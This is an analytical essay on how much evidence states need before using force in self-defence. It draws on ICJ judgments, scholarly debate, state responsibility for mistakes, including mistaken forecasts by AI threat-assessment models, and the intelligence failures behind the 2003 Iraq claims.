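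The United States also argued that the missile was the latest in a series of attacks. It cited two ships damaged by mines, shots fired at its helicopters, and an Iranian vessel, the *Iran Ajr*, that it said it had caught laying mines. The ICJ assumed for the sake of argument that Iran was behind all of these incidents and still found no armed attack. One of the damaged ships did not fly the American flag, the Court had seen no persuasive evidence that the helicopters were fired on, and nothing showed that the mines were meant for American ships in particular. The Court also reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the *Sea Isle City* specifically, only set to hit something in Kuwaiti waters.

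A state has to prove who attacked it and, it seems, that the attacker meant to hit it. The second requirement raises the burden of proof considerably. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the other side's command, and satellite imagery would not supply it.

### Oil Platforms: the mine and the *Samuel B. Roberts*

On 14 April 1988 the American warship USS *Samuel B. Roberts* hit a mine about 60 miles east of Bahrain, injuring ten sailors. Over the following days, American, Belgian and Dutch crews found several moored mines nearby, with Iranian serial numbers matching a series that the United States had found aboard the *Iran Ajr* the year before. On 18 April American forces attacked two more Iranian oil complexes, in a wider operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates. In its letter to the Security Council, the United States claimed to have "conclusive evidence" that Iran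 had recently manufactured the mines.

The ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It reasoned that both sides in the war were laying mines, so proof that Iran had mined other places did not establish who had laid this one. Iran had also suggested to the court that Iraq was responsible.

The physical evidence was much stronger than for the missile, but the serial numbers came from neighbouring mines, because the mine in question had exploded. They also identified the manufacturer, but not necessarily who laid the mines. Iraq could have been responsible only if a stray Iraqi mine had been floating or moored among the Iranian ones, or if Iraq had laid Iranian mines. Both are possible, but the Court did not say how likely it thought they were or what further evidence would have been enough. In Corfu Channel, it had used the damage and the type of mine to link the exploded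 mines to the surrounding minefield, but had been just as unwilling to say who laid the field.

The Court accepted that mining a single warship might be an armed attack. But "in view of all the circumstances", including the inconclusive evidence that Iran was responsible for the mining, it held that the United States had not proved such an attack.

### Oil Platforms: the targets and the missing standard

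The Court also found the American evidence of military activity on the platforms insufficient. The United States said the platforms had tracked ships, relayed messages for the Iranian navy and served as bases for attacks by helicopters and small boats, and it produced documents that its forces had seized on one of the complexes. Iran said that the few military personnel there were defending the platforms against Iraq, and that the Americans had mistranslated the documents and taken them out of context. The Court was "not sufficiently convinced" by the evidence about the complex that the United States attacked in 1987, and it had no evidence of military activity on the two attacked in 1988.

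The United States' own conduct also counted against it. It had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the Court that it had not thought attacking them was necessary. In the first raid, American forces had also hit one platform that was not in the original plan, as a "target of opportunity."

American lawyers had asked the Court to allow some discretion to a state that acts in good faith to protect its security. The Court refused, describing the requirement of necessity as "strict and objective". Under that test, a government could not justify force solely by showing that it sincerely trusted an AI model's warning.

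The finding on self-defence had little effect on the United States, because the Court rejected Iran's claim on the separate ground that the attacks had not interfered with commerce between the two countries. But Judges Higgins, Buergenthal and Owada, who voted with the majority, objected that the Court had not stated its standard of proof, according to James Green's *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*. Buergenthal asked which standard the "insufficient" evidence had failed to meet: convincing evidence, a preponderance, overwhelming evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Higgins thought that even if her colleagues did not want to set a general standard, they should have chosen one for this case and stated it. She had the same complaint about the Nicaragua judgment. The one principle she offered was that a graver charge requires more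 confidence in the evidence.

### Armed Activities: ranking the sources

Two years later the Court explained its method more openly but still did not name a standard. Congo had sued Uganda over its 1998 invasion. Uganda said its troops had entered eastern Congo with the Congolese president's consent, and that from 11 September 1998 it had acted in self-defence against rebels based there and against Congo's ally Sudan.

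The Court said it would be cautious with material that a party had prepared specially for the case or that came from a single source. It preferred evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge. It would pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which people acknowledged facts unfavorable to their own state, and to testimony from people directly involved in the events whom experienced judges had cross-examined. It would also give weight to material whose accuracy impartial people had not challenged, even before the litigation.

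Much of the best evidence of that last kind came from Uganda. In 2001 its government set up a judicial inquiry under Justice David Porter into the looting of Congo's natural resources, and the Ugandan military gave the inquiry a list of places with their "dates of capture". In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), the ICJ observed that the list dated the capture of Kisangani to 1 September 1998, ten days before Uganda said it had decided to defend itself. The Court found that Uganda had decided on its offensive in early August. It also examined a Ugandan high command paper of 11 September, in which only one of the five aims concerned something that had already happened and the rest were about preventing future dangers. A government's records from the time can therefore count heavily against the justification it gives later, and those records would presumably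 include the output of any model it consulted.

To justify self-defence against Congo, Uganda had to connect the Congolese government to the rebels of the Allied Democratic Forces, who had attacked Uganda from Congo. It offered press reports, other second-hand accounts and witness statements. The Court did not find this evidence "weighty and convincing", and it found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the attacks, directly or indirectly. The claim of self-defence failed because, even if the attacks together were grave enough to count as an armed attack, Congo was not responsible for them.

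Congo also failed to prove some of its claims. It argued that Uganda had created and controlled a rebel movement led by Jean-Pierre Bemba, and cited Bemba's own book, but the ICJ found that the cited pages did not support this. The Court did accept that Uganda had trained and armed the movement, because Uganda admitted it. Congo had drawn a line on a map joining the places where Ugandan troops had been, and asked the Court to treat everything behind it as occupied territory. The Court refused, but for one district, Ituri, it found clear evidence of occupation in a letter from the Ugandan commander appointing a governor.

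*Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* criticises this ranking because the Court set aside, for lack of corroboration, a large body of reports that a UN-affiliated network had compiled from UN agencies, aid organisations and the media. Kateka thought that reports which agreed on the main facts deserved more credit. His objection has some force, since these may be the only reports from a remote war zone. But the Court had warned in 1986 that agreement between reports is worth little if they all repeat the same source, and a reader often cannot tell whether they do.

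### Tests from other proceedings

The Court's strictest wording comes from its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the war of the 1990s. Citing Corfu Channel, the Court held that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". The judges had to be fully convinced both that the crime had taken place and that it was attributable to Serbia. They found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, relying heavily on the findings of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where lawyers had tested the evidence at trial. But they did not find that Serbia had directed it. The Court did find that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, a separate charge for which it required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

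It is unclear whether the "fully conclusive" standard also applies to accusations of armed attack. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025) groups the genocide cases under "fully conclusive" and the use-of-force cases under "conclusive", which suggests that the two standards differ only slightly, if at all.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries created to settle claims from their war of 1998 to 2000, explicitly required "clear and convincing evidence". On 19 December 2005, the same day as the judgment against Uganda, it ruled on who had broken the law by starting the war. Eritrea claimed self-defence, citing clashes near the border town of Badme on 6 and 7 May 1998. The two sides gave very different accounts of where the clashes happened and how many troops were involved. The Commission did not need to resolve these differences, because on either account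 the clashes were minor fights between small patrols, too slight to be an armed attack. The evidence showed that on 12 May Eritrea had attacked with at least two brigades, supported by tanks and artillery, and the Commission held Eritrea liable.

### What gave evidence more or less weight

The judges never published a scoring system, but the same features mattered in case after case:

- First-hand knowledge helped, and hearsay was worth little. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, described sea raids on Nicaragua in a sworn statement, but the Court noted that he had not taken part in them and had probably heard about them from others.
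- Independence helped too. The Court gave most credit to witnesses with nothing to gain from the result, and to experts it had appointed itself.
- A party's own evidence counted for most when it hurt that party's case. When it helped, the judges looked for support elsewhere.
- Evidence from the time of the events was better than evidence from years later, and the Court was wary of anything produced for the lawsuit.
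- Testing added weight, whether by cross-examination or by an experiment such as the blacked-out ship off Albania.
- Several reports counted as several only if they had separate origins.
- Evidence had to concern the incident in dispute. Fragments of other missiles, or proof of minelaying elsewhere, could suggest an answer but did not establish it.
- Form and provenance mattered. In Corfu Channel the Court refused a photostat of an extract unless it could have the complete original. In Nicaragua it distinguished between an official text and a newspaper's version of it, and between a speaker's own words and a translation.
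- Material that the judges could not examine or interpret for themselves, such as a coded document without anyone to explain the code, did little for the side that relied on it.

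## How strong the evidence must be, and what follows if it is wrong

The ICJ has never said how certain a state must be before it uses force in self-defence. Some lawyers want one strict standard for every case, some governments use a looser one, and others would accept weaker evidence when the feared attack is more severe. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state that acted on good evidence and turned out to be wrong has broken the law.

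### The case for one strict standard

Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a state needs clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. She bases this partly on what governments say about their own evidence. According to *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, she identified several occasions when the United States claimed to have "compelling" or "convincing" evidence, including the bombing of Libya in 1986, the raid on Iraq in 1993 after a plot to kill former President Bush, and the strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 after the bombing of two American embassies.

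These examples come from one state, and a government with strong evidence will publicize it without conceding that it needed that much. A government can also easily claim to meet the standard. The United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and many people later doubted the evidence.

James Green supports the same standard for a different reason. Self-defence is the only clearly recognised legal ground on which a state can decide by itself to go to war, and the state is the first to judge its own claim, so the right is easy to abuse. Green argues that if governments knew what quality of evidence they would have to produce, fewer would make weak claims, and a state that had been attacked would know what to collect. He thinks a balance of probabilities is too little to justify starting a war, but that it is unrealistic to expect proof beyond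 reasonable doubt from a state that urgently needs to defend itself.

Green argues against varying the standard between self-defence cases. He thinks Judge Higgins's principle that a graver charge requires more confidence makes sense when one case concerns genocide and another a trade agreement, but in self-defence cases the charge is always an armed attack. This is a little too simple, since a mine that damages one warship and an invasion may both be armed attacks, and accusing a state of invasion is surely worse. Green's proposal also covers only whether an armed attack occurred and who committed it, so a government acting on a forecast would still need to know how strongly it must prove imminence and necessity.

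Green finds a clear and convincing evidence standard, though not under that name, in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms judgments, because the ICJ rejected evidence that pointed towards an attack but did not settle the matter. He thinks the Court wavered in Armed Activities. It asked for convincing proof of attacks in eastern Congo, but for an alleged Ugandan airborne operation at Kitona, in the west, it seemed to ask only whether Uganda was more likely than not responsible. Green accepts that he is inferring all this from scattered phrases. He sees no bias towards either side in the wavering, but thinks it looks arbitrary.

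### A reasonable and objective basis

Governments that fight armed groups abroad have often preferred a looser standard. Just Security's *Self-Defense in International Law* (2019) traces Bethlehem's phrase, a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent, through speeches by three government lawyers. Brian Egan, the legal adviser to the US State Department, adopted it in April 2016, followed by the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, in January 2017 and his Australian counterpart, George Brandis, that May.

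The case for the formula is that an armed group rarely leaves proof of where it will strike next, so a state that insists on such proof may get it only after the attack. The word "objective" still means that a government cannot rely on sincere fear alone. Brandis added that a government must base its assessment on all the available evidence. Bethlehem's footnote to the formula is stricter, requiring "a high degree of confidence" based on credible information and all the information reasonably available.

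Just Security argues that the standard is dangerously unclear and probably low. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court needs a "reasonable basis" merely to open an investigation, and grounds for accusing someone may not be enough to establish that they are liable. The footnote also refers to "information" rather than "evidence", and much of what a government knows would carry little weight in court.

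This criticism is stronger against the phrase than against the footnote, because a conclusion that a state can reliably support with high confidence is close to clear and convincing evidence. It is unclear, however, whether the three governments also adopted the footnote. British leaders have not used consistent wording either. In 2015 David Cameron, then prime minister, told Parliament that there was "clear evidence" against two British men killed by airstrikes in Syria, and on another occasion he defended strikes there on a "solid basis of evidence".

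The wording of the standard would matter a great deal for an AI threat assessment. A model's forecast is information, and a government could argue that it is objective because no official's fears went into it. Under O'Connell's standard, the government would also have to show that the forecast made an attack highly probable.

### The view that no standard is settled

The ICJ may have no rule on the standard of proof, since neither its Statute nor its Rules set one. When treaties and custom provide no rule, the Court can borrow principles that national legal systems share, but *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* finds that those systems differ too much to supply one here. An English judge in a civil case asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, while French, German and Italian judges must be personally convinced. The author, Gian Maria Farnelli, concludes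 that choosing the standard is part of a court's inherent power to judge.

Farnelli sees a pattern in how the ICJ uses its discretion over the standard of proof. The strength of the evidence it requires depends on how grave the allegation is and whether the other side has produced evidence against it. If he is right, a lawyer can roughly predict how the Court will treat a claim even though it never names the standard.

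Bills's 2025 doctoral thesis, which covers the Court's practice across many kinds of dispute, also finds limits on the Court's flexibility. In boundary cases, where both states want a line on a map, the Court tends to choose the option that the evidence makes most plausible. It requires stronger evidence when a finding would damage a state's reputation or affect its sovereignty. Bills labels the standard "clear and convincing" in Nicaragua, "conclusive" in Oil Platforms and "convincing" in Armed Activities. All three labels suggest a standard higher than the balance of probabilities, though her use of three different labels lends some support to Green's complaint.

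Her explanation for the Court's caution weakens the argument that governments should copy it. The Court cannot compel states to hand over evidence, depends on their consent, and risks its reputation if it condemns a state on doubtful proof. These are good reasons for judges to be careful, but they have little to do with how sure a government should be that missiles are on their way. Governments have their own reason to be careful, because a mistaken strike would kill people.

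### Letting the standard vary with the danger

In Corfu Channel, Judge Krylov dissented partly because "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities". Other lawyers think that decisions about self-defence have to rest on probabilities, and that the required probability should depend on the stakes. In 2009 Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, defended a flexible test of reasonableness for using force against states that might have weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons are easy to hide, so a fixed and demanding standard could reward a state for hiding them well.

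A simple formula makes the idea of a sliding scale precise. Suppose a government must decide tonight whether to strike an adversary. Let p be the probability that the adversary will attack, E the harm of a mistaken strike, and A the harm that striking would avert. A strike will be a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × E. Holding back has an expected cost of p × A. Striking is the less costly choice when p × A is greater than (1 − p) × E, which rearranges to:

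p > E / (E + A)

| Harm that striking would avert, compared with the harm of a mistaken strike | Probability of attack needed to justify striking |
|---|---|
| One third as great | 75 percent |
| Equal | 50 percent |
| Three times as great | 25 percent |
| Nine times as great | 10 percent |
| Ninety-nine times as great | 1 percent |

One objection is that the formula permits war on weak evidence. Suppose a mistaken strike would kill 2,000 people and the feared attack would kill 18,000, which puts the threshold at 10 percent. If governments faced ten crises at that threshold and struck every time, they would be wrong in about nine, killing 18,000 people in countries that were not going to attack, and would save 18,000 people in the tenth. Under the formula, the deaths and the lives saved balance out, but many people would reject that conclusion because those killed in the nine mistaken strikes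 posed no danger to anyone.

Defenders of the sliding scale can reply that a strict standard also leads to deaths. With the same numbers and a 40 percent probability of attack, a government that must have clear and convincing evidence has to wait, even though the expected deaths are 7,200 from waiting and 1,200 from a mistaken strike. Defenders can add that E should include everything that follows from a mistaken strike, such as retaliation, a long war and a weaker ban on force. If all of that is as bad as the attack itself, the threshold goes back up to 50 percent.

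The reply's arithmetic is correct, but the government that wants to strike also estimates the harms. If A and E are equal, but the government doubles its estimate of A and halves its estimate of E, the threshold drops from 50 to 20 percent, even though the government has learned nothing new about its adversary.

Using the formula may also make an attack more likely. If the adversary knows that the government will strike when it puts the probability of an attack at 10 percent, the adversary has more reason to strike first, which raises that probability. Both sides could then reach their thresholds for striking even if neither wanted a war.

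The formula also compares striking now with doing nothing, but a government usually has other choices, such as talking, moving its aircraft out of range or waiting a week for better intelligence. If it can do any of these and still defend itself later, a strike does not meet the condition of necessity, even if the formula favours it. At most, the sliding scale could help at the last moment when defence is still possible. Even then, A should be the harm that a strike is expected to avert, so A is halved if the strike has only half a chance of stopping the attack.

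Higgins's principle requires more confidence for graver charges, and preparing a nuclear attack is about as grave as a charge can be. The sliding scale requires less confidence in that case. Both make sense, because Higgins was concerned with the state that might be wrongly accused, while the sliding scale mostly protects the state that might be hit. A law could take account of both by lowering the standard as the danger grows, but never below "more likely than not". That would rule out a war on a 10 percent chance, but the government would sometimes have to wait for an attack that the sliding scale would have had it prevent.

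An AI model would make the sliding scale more tempting because it would produce a figure for p in seconds. But the formula's result is only as reliable as that figure, and E and A would still be largely matters of judgment.

### Whether leaders must meet a court's standard in advance

Judges apply a standard of proof to past events, after both sides have had years to find evidence and have presented it. A leader deciding whether to use force has one side's intelligence and perhaps an hour. On one view, a standard of proof is therefore a rule for courts, and a government about to use force must instead make a reasonable judgment with what it knows. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by international lawyers to the law on cyber operations, takes this approach. It would judge a state's belief that it faces an armed attack only on the information available at the time.

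Green thinks the two cannot be separated so easily. A state that does not know what a court will require cannot know whether its decision is safe, and the Court's standard would do little to limit abuse if it applied only to the few cases that reach The Hague. He accepts that the evidence may become public only after the event, and that an ICJ judgment binds only the states in that case, but he still expects that other governments would treat a clearly stated standard as authoritative.

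Evidence that emerges after a strike can also help a state. In Oil Platforms, the United States relied partly on documents that its forces had seized on one of the complexes it attacked, so it could not have known their contents when it decided to strike. If a court asks only whether an armed attack occurred, a government that acted on a hunch and later found proof would win, while one that acted on excellent intelligence that proved false would lose.

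The ICJ has considered what governments thought at the time. It treated the lack of American complaints about Iran's oil platforms as evidence against the United States, and it examined a Ugandan high command document to determine Uganda's real aims. But it used such evidence to doubt claims of self-defence, and it has never accepted a claim on the ground that the government's belief was reasonable.

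A cautious government would aim for clear and convincing evidence before it acts, whether or not the law strictly requires it, because a court would be most likely to apply that test if it ever heard the case. The argument for judging leaders by what they could reasonably have known is much stronger in a *Caroline*-type emergency, when missiles are minutes away.

### If the state was wrong

The most direct reading of Article 51 makes no allowance for mistakes, because it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", not if a government believes that one has occurred. Oil Platforms supports this reading, since the ICJ called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective". But the United States did not argue in that case that it had made an honest mistake about who attacked it, so the Court did not have to decide whether such a mistake would excuse a state. A state whose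 claim of self-defence fails may owe large reparations. In 2022 the Court ordered Uganda, whose claim had failed, to pay Congo $325 million.

Some governments have supported excusing a reasonable mistake. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after taking it for an attacking fighter jet. The United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for a mistake of this kind, and Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. Iran denied that it was a mistake, and argued that even a mistaken identification would have been grossly negligent. Iran sued at the ICJ, but the two states settled in 1996 before the Court ruled.

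Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, returned to the question in 2020, after Iran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down near Tehran. He tentatively accepted an excuse for honest and objectively reasonable mistakes, but only for on-the-spot reactions that would meet the *Caroline* test, with "no moment for deliberation". This might cover an air defence crew with seconds to decide, but not a president who considers a war for two weeks, however good the intelligence seemed.

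In Gibraltar in 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army because they had been told that the three could set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told, and did not blame them for firing. It still found that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. By analogy, a state could be at fault for passing on a threat assessment as if it were certain, even if the pilot or president who relied on it believed it in good faith.

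Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues for holding a state responsible whether or not it was at fault, provided that its conduct caused the harm. Most writers instead think that a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it uses force intentionally, and those who have considered the point closely usually require an intention to use force against the particular state that was hit.

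One of Buchan's examples is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The crew was using an out-of-date map. Writers who require intention point out that China did not specifically accuse the United States of breaching the ban on force. Buchan answers that China called the bombing an attack and said that "whether deliberate or not, the incident was a blatant transgression of international law". Russia and Iraq said that it violated the UN Charter. The statements fit his view, but they are not conclusive, since both countries had other reasons to condemn NATO's campaign.

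When Cameroon sued Nigeria over Nigerian troops in the disputed Bakassi Peninsula, Nigeria argued that even if the land was not its own, it had made a "reasonable mistake". In 2002 the ICJ ruled that the land was Cameroon's. It did not decide whether the mistake mattered, because it thought the ruling sufficiently addressed the injury.

Buchan's better arguments are practical. A state's intent is very hard to prove, and requiring proof of it favours whoever fired. He also points to recent government statements on cyber operations. Australia and New Zealand would count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union would count those that a state expected. On this view, the state is responsible for what it could have foreseen. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) predicts that AI will push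 the law further in this direction, because it is hard to find a human intention behind what a partly autonomous system does.

### If the model was wrong

Buchan is mainly concerned with AI systems that use force when nobody meant them to, such as a drone that misidentifies its target. But if a model wrongly predicts that a neighbour will attack, and leaders order a strike because of it, they intend to use force against the state they hit. Even writers who require intention would find it in this case. The government could avoid responsibility only by arguing that it acted in self-defence and made an excusable mistake.

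A state remains responsible for its decisions when it uses a model. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, which concerns the conduct of war, argues that the commander who authorises the use of autonomous weapons remains the link to the state. That link is even clearer when a model only advises and a president gives the order. The article also attributes the difficult questions to the law's unclear treatment of mistakes, not to AI.

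Katie Johnston takes a similar view of the armed-attack threshold in *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (International Law Studies, 2026), the volume that also contains Buchan's article. She argues that an armed attack is determined by its scale and effects and has no mental element, so it makes no difference whether a human or a machine started it or whether either was mistaken. A state hit because of a false alarm may therefore have suffered an armed attack and have a right to defend itself. If it does so, the model's prediction may cause the attack it predicted.

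The state that made the error could limit the damage by admitting it at once and ending its attack. The victim would then struggle to show that it needed force to prevent another strike. The admission would have to be believable, though, which might mean letting an adversary examine records of how the model reached its estimate.

The same situation shows why it matters whether a reasonable mistake is a justification or an excuse. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves the act wrongful but frees the person who did it from responsibility. If a reasonable mistake justified the first strike, the victim would have no right to resist it, because a state cannot claim self-defence against lawful self-defence. If the mistake only excused the strike, the victim would keep that right. But courts normally consider excuses one case at a time, and the international lawyer Vidmar notes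 that the lack of an international court with compulsory jurisdiction is a serious obstacle to recognising them in international law.

If international law excuses reasonable mistakes, a government would probably have to show that relying on the model was reasonable, not just that the model was usually right. Its case would be weak if nobody had tested the system on similar crises, or if leaders had ignored analysts' doubts about its output. It would be weaker still if leaders had days to check the forecast against other intelligence and chose not to. Milanovic's limit on the excuse would probably exclude most AI threat assessments, since a forecast that gives leaders weeks to prepare also gives them time to deliberate.

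A government might instead plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event makes it impossible to comply with the law. This would almost certainly fail, because a wrong estimate does not make it impossible to hold fire, and a state cannot use the defence if it accepted the risk of what went wrong. Even a state with a valid excuse may have to pay for the damage.

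The hardest case is an error caused by someone else. Suppose a third state secretly feeds false data into a model so that its owner will attack a rival. Although the third state has not fired anything, there is a good argument that it is responsible for causing the strike if it could foresee it. On Buchan's view, the model's owner would also be responsible because it ordered the strike. Under a rule that excuses reasonable mistakes, the owner's responsibility might depend on how well it had protected the model's data. Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, observes that lawyers have not yet fully worked out how mistakes of fact affect state responsibility, and they have even less guidance when an adversary planted the mistake.

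## The evidence against Iraq put to the Security Council in 2003

The United States and Britain argued that the Security Council had already authorised the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and they relied on this argument more than on self-defence. Resolution 678 of 1990 had allowed states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Resolution 687 of 1991 had set the terms of the ceasefire, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. In November 2002, resolution 1441 found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. The two governments said that Iraq had failed to comply and that its breach revived the 1990 authorisation. Many other governments and lawyers answered that only the Council could revive it.

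The Iraq case is a test of how governments present and check evidence of a threat, and it settles nothing about self-defence. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, made the main presentation on 5 February 2003. In the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (Powell, 2003), he asked whether the world should run the risk that Saddam Hussein would "some day" use his weapons. Even if every claim in the speech had been true, the speech would have fallen far short of proving that an attack was imminent.

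The resolutions also reversed the usual burden of proof. Iraq had to show that it had disarmed, so a gap in its records could count against it. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, accepted this, but he pointed out in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) that a gap does not prove that a weapon exists. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and he warned the Council not to "jump to the conclusion that they exist". If the United States had claimed self-defence, it would have had the burden of proof, and the missing records would have counted against it, as the missing missile fragments did in *Oil Platforms*.

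Two later investigations let readers check Powell's claims one by one. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched Iraq after the invasion. In 2004 President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out why the intelligence had been wrong. The Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study* (2005), reconstructs what the agencies knew before the war.

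### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a fast-turning tube called a rotor. Iraq said that they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the purpose of the tubes, though he acknowledged disagreement for few of his other claims. He said most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. He gave his own reasons "as an old Army trooper": Iraq had specified tubes much more precise than comparable American rockets needed, and the latest batch had a smooth anodised coating, which seemed to him wasted effort on a rocket that would soon be blown to shrapnel.

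"Most" was roughly right as a count of agencies, but the nuclear technology experts were in the minority. The Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets, and the State Department's own intelligence bureau agreed. According to the commission, the tubes had the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions as rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's conventional weapons experts nevertheless called rocket use "highly unlikely". Their two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the size of Iraq's rocket, although the Department of Energy had published it in August 2001.

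In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested checking the tubes against the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 a tube for a less precise version.

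Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story, which made their theory almost impossible to disprove, because saying nothing about rockets would have looked suspicious too.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported on the tubes on 7 March. His inspectors had obtained Iraqi design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They found that Iraq had first set the tubes' tolerances by measuring a few imported rockets, and that successive committees had changed them as the rocket project stalled. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges, and that Iraq would have struggled to adapt them for that use.

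The Iraq Survey Group agreed, though it found some details that needed explaining. Shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality domestic tubes, so it is not obvious why it kept trying to import such precise ones. The investigators blamed a demanding boss and frightened engineers who tightened the specifications to look effective. The error about the tubes was the least excusable because it concerned a technical question about objects the United States already had.

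### The forged uranium documents

Eight days before Powell spoke, Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. Powell left this claim out of his speech.

A foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports in late 2001 and early 2002. One contained the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement for Niger to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about the reported sale. A former prime minister told Wilson he knew of no such contract, but said he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and assumed it wanted to discuss yellowcake.

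In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the underlying documents to the American embassy in Rome. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted them almost at once. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies for months, and they kept repeating the claim to officials without mentioning the doubts. The commission found that the IAEA recognised the documents as forgeries immediately after receiving them. They had faulty letterheads and cited an outdated law, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. ElBaradei told the Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic". The CIA withdrew the three reports in early April, after the war had begun.

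In July 2004, Lord Butler's inquiry into British intelligence judged that the British statement had been well-founded because it also rested on other intelligence. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had looked for uranium abroad after 1991, only an offer from a Ugandan businessman that Iraq appears to have turned down.

The documents also supported an agreement between agencies that was weaker than it looked. Every agency except the State Department's bureau concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Most relied on the tubes and gave little weight to the Niger evidence, while the Department of Energy rejected the tubes and relied partly on the Niger evidence. Each side thought the other's main evidence was poor, but the estimate recorded them as agreeing. A Department of Energy analyst later told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before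 the war" and say that Iraq had no such programme.

### Mobile laboratories and Curveball

The most vivid part of the speech described biological weapons factories on trucks and railway wagons. Powell showed drawings of them and said that Iraq had at least seven, on perhaps 18 trucks. He said his main witness was an Iraqi chemical engineer who had supervised one and was present in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell said that three other sources supported the engineer's account.

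The engineer was an asylum seeker whom American intelligence called Curveball and had never been able to question. Germany's intelligence service interviewed him and passed summaries to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which distributed them. The agency saw itself as a "conduit" and did not check whether he was telling the truth. The table shows how much each source had contributed, according to the commission's findings.

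| Powell's description | Reports on mobile facilities | What became of the source |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineer and eyewitness (Curveball) | Almost 100 | The CIA declared his reporting fabricated in May 2004 |
| Civil engineer "in a position to know" | One | He contradicted his own account in October 2003 |
| A third source, who reported in summer 2002 | One | The commission called him problematic but kept the details classified |
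| An Iraqi major who had defected | One | American officials had identified him as a fabricator in May 2002, nine months before the speech |

The major's case was a clerical failure. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the notice to it. Analysts had to remember which report was his, and within months they were using it again. An agency official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February where Powell's staff checked the speech, but did not realise that some of its information came from the major. A government that feeds old reports to an AI model could easily repeat the mistake.

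Several people had doubted Curveball for years. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path his trucks supposedly used. Analysts dismissed this and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them. Another foreign service wrote in April 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of what he reported.

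In the autumn of 2002 a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service that handled Curveball. By the chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator. That December, an officer from the division argued at a heated meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. A CIA weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and she won the argument. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in the service's country warned that "no one has been able to verify this information".

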